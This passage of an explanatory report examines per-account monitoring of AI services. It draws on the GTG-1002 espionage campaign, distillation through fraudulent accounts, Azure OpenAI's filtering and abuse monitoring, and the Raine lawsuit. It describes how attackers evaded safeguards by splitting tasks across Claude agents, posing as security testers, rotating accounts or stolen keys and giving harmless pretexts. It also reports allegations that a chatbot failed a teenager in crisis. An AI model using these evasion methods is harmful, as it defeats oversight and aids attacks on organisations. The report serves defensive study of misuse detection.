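The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which the team hadn't designed it for. Attackers tend to reuse variants of the same jailbreak, even when they switch accounts, so the attempts collect in one cluster. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. More text within the same conversation helped only up to about 8,000 tokens.

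This is some evidence that examining requests in batches does help to reveal a search for jailbreaks.

Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. A large provider probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, so neither set of results shows how the monitor would perform there.

### GTG-1002: a real attack in small pieces

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used the coding agent Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

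The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided the attack into technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking a password, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation", since real security testers do the same things. The software tracked the whole attack and combined results from many sessions, so the agents could do their parts without the full plan.

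Anthropic attributes the detection to the "sustained nature of the attack" but doesn't name the signal that triggered it. It estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and reports peaks of thousands of requests, at several per second. A stateless guard would miss this pattern. High volume alone doesn't prove harm, though, since a legitimate company's coding agents can also work quickly for hours.

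Anthropic investigated for ten days. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations where appropriate and worked with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began work on detecting autonomous attacks earlier and on new ways to investigate operations spread over many sessions.

Anthropic used the record to connect the tasks, but only after some intrusions had succeeded. It doesn't report when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long detection took. It also doesn't explain how the attackers divided the work among the banned accounts. So the case is good evidence that attackers split tasks across sessions, but weaker evidence that they split them across accounts to avoid detection.

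Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse, which it found through automated safeguards and staff investigations. GTG-1002's methods have also spread. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) reports them among every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to individuals, and notes that publicly available software now provides much of the same tooling.

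### When an account isn't one person

A per-user record relies on the assumption that each account belongs to one actor and each actor has one account. Brown and colleagues (2025) argue that opening new accounts takes an attacker time and money, and that switching between accounts may itself look unusual, but some groups evidently use multiple accounts anyway.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic attributes the accounts to three Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, based largely on its own investigation.

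The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy developer could easily reach. Anthropic connected them through network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and in DeepSeek's case also noticed shared payment methods and coordinated timing. The content of the prompts also helped connect them. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which is harmless by itself, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Clustering should work well on such traffic because the requests are similar, but the pieces of a split task may not be.

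Banning accounts doesn't necessarily stop the actor behind them. Anthropic reports that when it banned nearly 5,000 accounts it attributes to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a record for one account could mix activity from several companies.

Stolen API keys cause a different problem, because the provider attributes the attacker's requests to the key's owner. In another of Anthropic's cases, a hacktivist campaign against European political organisations ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. Its software rotated among the keys so that its requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic.

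| Who uses the account | What its record contains | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker with many accounts | One piece of the task in each | No account looks suspicious enough |
| An attacker with a stolen key | The attacker's requests and the owner's | The owner's requests hide the attack, or the owner gets blocked too |
| A reseller's customers | Requests from many strangers | One customer's misuse counts against the rest |
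| A company's employees, through one gateway | Requests from all of them | Unrelated questions look like one person's plan |

The company in the last row can reduce the problem by passing on a separate ID for each employee. It can also keep its own record, and is often better placed to do so than the model provider. An employee normally has one company login and can't easily create another, so the contractor would have trouble spreading his payroll questions over several identities. He could still ask general questions from a private account, but only the company's chatbot could tell him who approves changes to bank details.

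A public chatbot has no such logins. Its provider could combine the two kinds of link by first grouping accounts that share a payment card or network address, then looking for related requests within each group. But a university's students may also share a network address, so the provider could mistake hundreds of strangers for one suspicious user.

Stricter identity checks would make new accounts more expensive, as Brown and colleagues suggest. These checks would do less against stolen keys, because the rightful owner has already passed them.

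## Monitoring accounts over time: Azure OpenAI and the Raine lawsuit

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to companies through Azure OpenAI, which checks the same traffic in two ways. A content filter checks each call by itself, while a separate system called abuse monitoring looks for patterns in a customer's use over time. Both look mainly for people who misuse the service. The lawsuit against OpenAI over the death of a teenager, Adam Raine, concerns a user who was a danger to himself. It raises the question of what a provider should do when warning signs build up over months.

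### Two systems on one service

Azure OpenAI's content filter works much like other stateless guards. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, it runs prompts and answers through classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rates the severity as safe, low, medium or high. If a prompt reaches a level that the customer's settings block, the application gets an HTTP 400 error. Microsoft doesn't store prompts or answers for filtering. If the filter is down or too slow, it fails open, and only an error entry in the response shows that the check didn't run.

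Abuse monitoring also starts with classifier results, but it combines them over time. Microsoft describes a score that depends on how often a customer's traffic contains harmful content, how severe that content is, how the pattern develops and whether the behaviour looks intentional. Repeated jailbreak attempts, for example, count as a sign of intent.

Suppose two customers each trigger the violence classifier 100 times in a month. One is a crime-fiction publisher that sent a million requests, and its findings are mild and evenly spread. The other sent 500 requests, and most of its findings are severe and come with jailbreak attempts. With the same settings, the filter would treat them alike, but abuse monitoring should give the second customer a much higher score.

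| | Content filter | Abuse monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| What it judges | One prompt or answer | A customer's traffic over time |
| What text Microsoft stores | None | Prompts and answers for human review |
| Who may read the text | Nobody | Microsoft staff, if the system has flagged it |
| What can follow | An error or a cut-off answer | An email, then possibly suspension |
| Who can change it | Any customer can adjust the thresholds, but switching it off needs approval | Approved customers only |

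### What Microsoft keeps and who reads it

When abuse monitoring flags a customer's traffic, it may select a sample of prompts and answers for review. A language model normally reviews the sample first, and Microsoft doesn't store the text for that step. Microsoft employees may review it when the automated review is unavailable or its result is too uncertain.

Microsoft stores the text for human review in the customer's own region and keeps each customer's data logically separate. According to Microsoft, its employees can open only text that the system has flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern. They need a manager's approval and a secured workstation, and they must be in the European Economic Area if the model is deployed there.

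Microsoft's data page doesn't specify how long Microsoft keeps this text. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a question on Microsoft's customer forum, Simon (2025) pointed out that a September 2024 version of the page gave a 30-day limit, which Microsoft had since removed. Someone replied that the limit still applies. A company that has to state a retention period to its own customers should get the figure from Microsoft in writing.

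The old version also said that Microsoft stored all prompts and generated content, while the current one refers to a sample selected for review. When a provider discovers a new kind of misuse, it can search for earlier cases if it has kept everything for 30 days, but it can't recover messages that its classifiers passed if it has kept only flagged text.

If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Severe or recurring abuse can lead to suspension or termination without that chance.

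### What Microsoft loses without the text

Companies that handle text they can't let Microsoft's staff read, such as patient notes, can apply for modified abuse monitoring, which ends both the storage and the human review. Microsoft accepts applications only from customers who have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme, and may apply stricter criteria for some advanced models. Approved customers can check that the "ContentLogging" setting is false.

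The exemption doesn't cover everything Azure stores. If an application uses the Responses API to keep its message history, that history stays in the customer's Azure resource until the customer deletes it. For preview versions of its generative AI features, Microsoft also reserves the right to store inputs and outputs for abuse monitoring, unless other terms apply.

Under modified monitoring, automated systems may still review prompts and answers as they pass through. Microsoft can limit a customer's access if these systems find severe or recurring abuse. To recognise recurring abuse, Microsoft presumably keeps some record of earlier findings, such as dates and severity scores, but it doesn't describe one.

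Scores alone don't show why a classifier flagged a message. Forty messages flagged for violence in a week could come from a novelist or from someone writing threats, and a reviewer who reads a few of them can usually tell which. Microsoft warns that detection "may be less accurate" without human review, though it gives no figures. Lower accuracy could mean more false alarms, more missed abuse, or both.

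A record of scores also can't connect messages that looked harmless, such as the contractor's four payroll questions. Connecting them requires stored text, which the per-user buffer and AIDR's linked logs provide. Azure's default monitoring would probably miss the four questions too, because it reviews only what its classifiers have already flagged.

Microsoft monitors the company that pays for Azure OpenAI, and that company may have thousands of users of its own. Suppose a counselling service has 2,000 users, whose messages trigger the self-harm classifier 10,000 times a week. If one user goes from triggering it 3 times a week to 20, the total rises by 0.17%. Microsoft is unlikely to notice this, but the counselling service could easily notice it if it kept a count for each user.

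Qiyang (2024), in *Introducing Risks & safety monitoring feature in Azure OpenAI Service*, announced a Microsoft tool that gives companies "insights on potentially abusive end-users". But a user in a crisis isn't abusing the service, so a company would have to look for a different pattern to identify one.

### What the Raine complaint alleges

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had used ChatGPT regularly since September 2024, at first mainly for schoolwork. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court on 26 August 2025.

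The Raine family's *First Amended Complaint*, written by their lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image Adam Raine sent. The system allegedly flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The complaint also alleges that flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, and that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

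If these figures are right, a strict threshold on single messages would have missed most of the warning signs. A 90% threshold would have caught 23 of the 377 messages, or 6%. A weekly count of flagged messages would have shown at least a sixfold rise, and the provider could have kept that count without storing any text.

The complaint also alleges that his use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April. If a "chat" here means a message, about 1% of his messages were flagged in April, and that share may hardly have changed since the winter. A monitor that tracked the share of flagged messages could therefore have missed a rise that was obvious from the count.

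The last image Adam Raine uploaded, on the day he died, allegedly scored 0% for self-harm risk. His family's lawyers argue that months of earlier conversations made its meaning clear, but a detector that scores each image by itself can't use those conversations.

It is unclear who produced these scores and when. The lawyers write that OpenAI's systems tracked the conversations in real time, but they attribute the 0% score to the Moderation API, a scoring service that OpenAI also offers to developers. The lawyers may have run the chat history through it after his death. If so, the scores would show that a stateless detector could flag many of the messages, but not that OpenAI had flagged them at the time. OpenAI's internal records could settle this.

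ChatGPT's memory feature, which stores details about users across conversations to personalise answers, had allegedly recorded that Adam Raine was 16 and that he called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline". His family's lawyers argue that the model still treated each new interaction as innocent. If this is right, the service already had some of the information a stateful monitor needs but used it only to adapt its replies.

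### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) covers a November 2025 court filing in which OpenAI argues that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In the filing, OpenAI also cites his statements to ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. OpenAI has also argued that he got past ChatGPT's warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions.

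The complaint, as Fortune (2025) summarises it, alleges that the chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources but often didn't. Both accounts could be true, since a chatbot could give 100 referrals over seven months and still leave most of 377 flagged messages without one. A referral also responds to a single message, and if the hundredth is the same as the first, the provider is still treating each message as new.

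The complaint quotes a post about safeguards that OpenAI published on the day the Raines sued. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards "work more reliably in common, short exchanges" and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

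The complaint also cites test results from OpenAI. GPT-4o, the model Raine used, scored 100% on self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests but 73.5% in multi-turn tests. The multi-turn tests may also have used harder questions, so conversation length may not explain the whole difference.

These weaknesses concern the model, which reads the conversation so far and can go wrong because of it. A stateless classifier has an advantage here because it scores each message separately, so it should give a message the same score whether it comes first or five-thousandth. By the complaint's figures, the classifier, which judged single messages, was still flagging them in April, so it may have remained more reliable than the model.

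### Later changes and the state of the case

OpenAI said in August 2025 that its newer model, GPT-5, was less sycophantic and better at avoiding emotional reliance. In September it announced parental controls. It withdrew GPT-4o from the consumer app on 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

A newer lawsuit alleges a similar failure after that date. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that the boy's parents accuse OpenAI of failing to intervene even though it could flag dangerous conversations. They allege that he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days before he died in April 2026, and that nobody alerted them. These claims are unproven as well.

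The Raine case appears to still be open, with no verdict or settlement in public reports up to mid-October 2026. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a California court consolidated another suit by the Raines' law firm with a dozen similar cases, though the article doesn't name Raine among them. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general announced suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026.

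### Detection, aggregation and action

A monitoring system can miss a harmful message, fail to add up the messages it detects, or recognise a pattern without anyone acting on it. Azure and the Raine case provide examples of each failure.

| Failure | Allegation in the Raine case | Possible case on Azure | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The last image scored 0% | The filter rates a harmful prompt as safe | A better detector, or more context |
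| Aggregation | Flagged messages rose for months, and the response didn't change | One user's findings disappear in a company's total | A record for each user |
| Action | OpenAI tracked the crisis but never stopped a conversation | A company ignores Microsoft's warning email | A rule for what happens next, and someone responsible for it |

The Raines' lawyers argue that OpenAI recognised the crisis and chose not to act, but 377 separate scores don't amount to recognising a pattern. If no program or employee looked at the account as a whole, OpenAI failed to combine the scores, and the remedy would be a per-user record. If a system identified the account as high-risk, OpenAI already had that record and needed a better response. The complaint claims that OpenAI's technology could analyse whole conversations and "would have revealed" the warning signs, which suggests that the lawyers don't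 know of OpenAI running any such analysis at the time.

As more specific evidence of OpenAI's policy, the plaintiffs cite a May 2024 instruction that the model should never "change or quit the conversation" when users discuss suicide or self-harm. They contrast this with requests for copyrighted text, which ChatGPT refuses. Under such an instruction, the model would have continued the conversation no matter how accurate the detector was.

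Stopping the conversation could leave someone in a crisis alone, or send them to another chatbot with weaker safeguards. The provider could instead continue the conversation but withhold dangerous information, bring in a trained person, or contact the parents of a minor. Each response requires a different degree of certainty, because mistakenly calling someone's parents can do much more harm than unnecessarily showing a hotline number.

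Azure's procedure would be a poor model for such cases. An email asking the user to explain his behaviour wouldn't help, and suspending his account might make things worse. Azure's score also depends partly on signs of intent, such as jailbreak attempts. A person in distress may show none, so a monitor built to find abusers could rank him below someone who is only testing the filter.

### Costs of keeping a record

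Unlike a guard that checks each message before the user gets an answer, account monitoring doesn't have to finish within a second. When flagged messages increase over four months, even weekly reviews provide many chances to catch the increase. But weekly reviews are too slow for a crisis that develops overnight, so they can't replace checks on single messages.

Human review is expensive at this scale. OpenAI estimated in late 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, or 1.2 million people, express suicidal thoughts or plans in a given week. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each, OpenAI would need about 5,000 full-time reviewers. If it used per-user counts to select the 2% whose counts rose most steeply, it would need about 100. The other 98% would get only an automated response, and some of them would be in serious danger.

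The work can also harm the reviewers. Contract workers in Nairobi who reviewed graphic text and images for OpenAI in 2021 and 2022 have alleged long-term psychological harm.

Storing a count is less intrusive than storing a transcript, but a list of users with rising self-harm scores is still sensitive health information. It could do great damage if it leaked or if an employer obtained it. A provider could limit the risk by keeping only weekly counts, deleting them after a few months, and letting staff read a user's messages only when that user's count rises sharply. To allow that review, it would still have to store recent messages for at least a few weeks.

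OpenAI exempts some business customers from storage or human review, but it can withdraw the exemption for particular models after written notice. It then keeps the customer's content in encrypted logs that its staff may not review unless the law requires it. This should let automated systems look for patterns without exposing the text to employees, but nobody can correct a false alarm by reading the messages. A company that has promised its own clients that no provider will store their text might also be unable to use those models.

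If Microsoft mistook the counselling service's self-harm findings for abuse and suspended its Azure access, 2,000 users would lose the service, some of them in the middle of a crisis. The service could explain, but if it had chosen modified monitoring, Microsoft would have no stored text to check the explanation against. Microsoft may ask such customers to accept human review to reduce the risk of future restrictions. A customer that wants to avoid this should keep its own logs, so choosing modified monitoring may only move the sensitive archive from Microsoft to the customer.

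The courts may also influence how much providers record. In a Florida case over a mass shooting, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If providers are liable only for dangers they recognised, a company that never adds up the warnings about an account is legally safer than one that does. Courts could remove this incentive by judging providers on what they could reasonably have recognised from the signals they already had.
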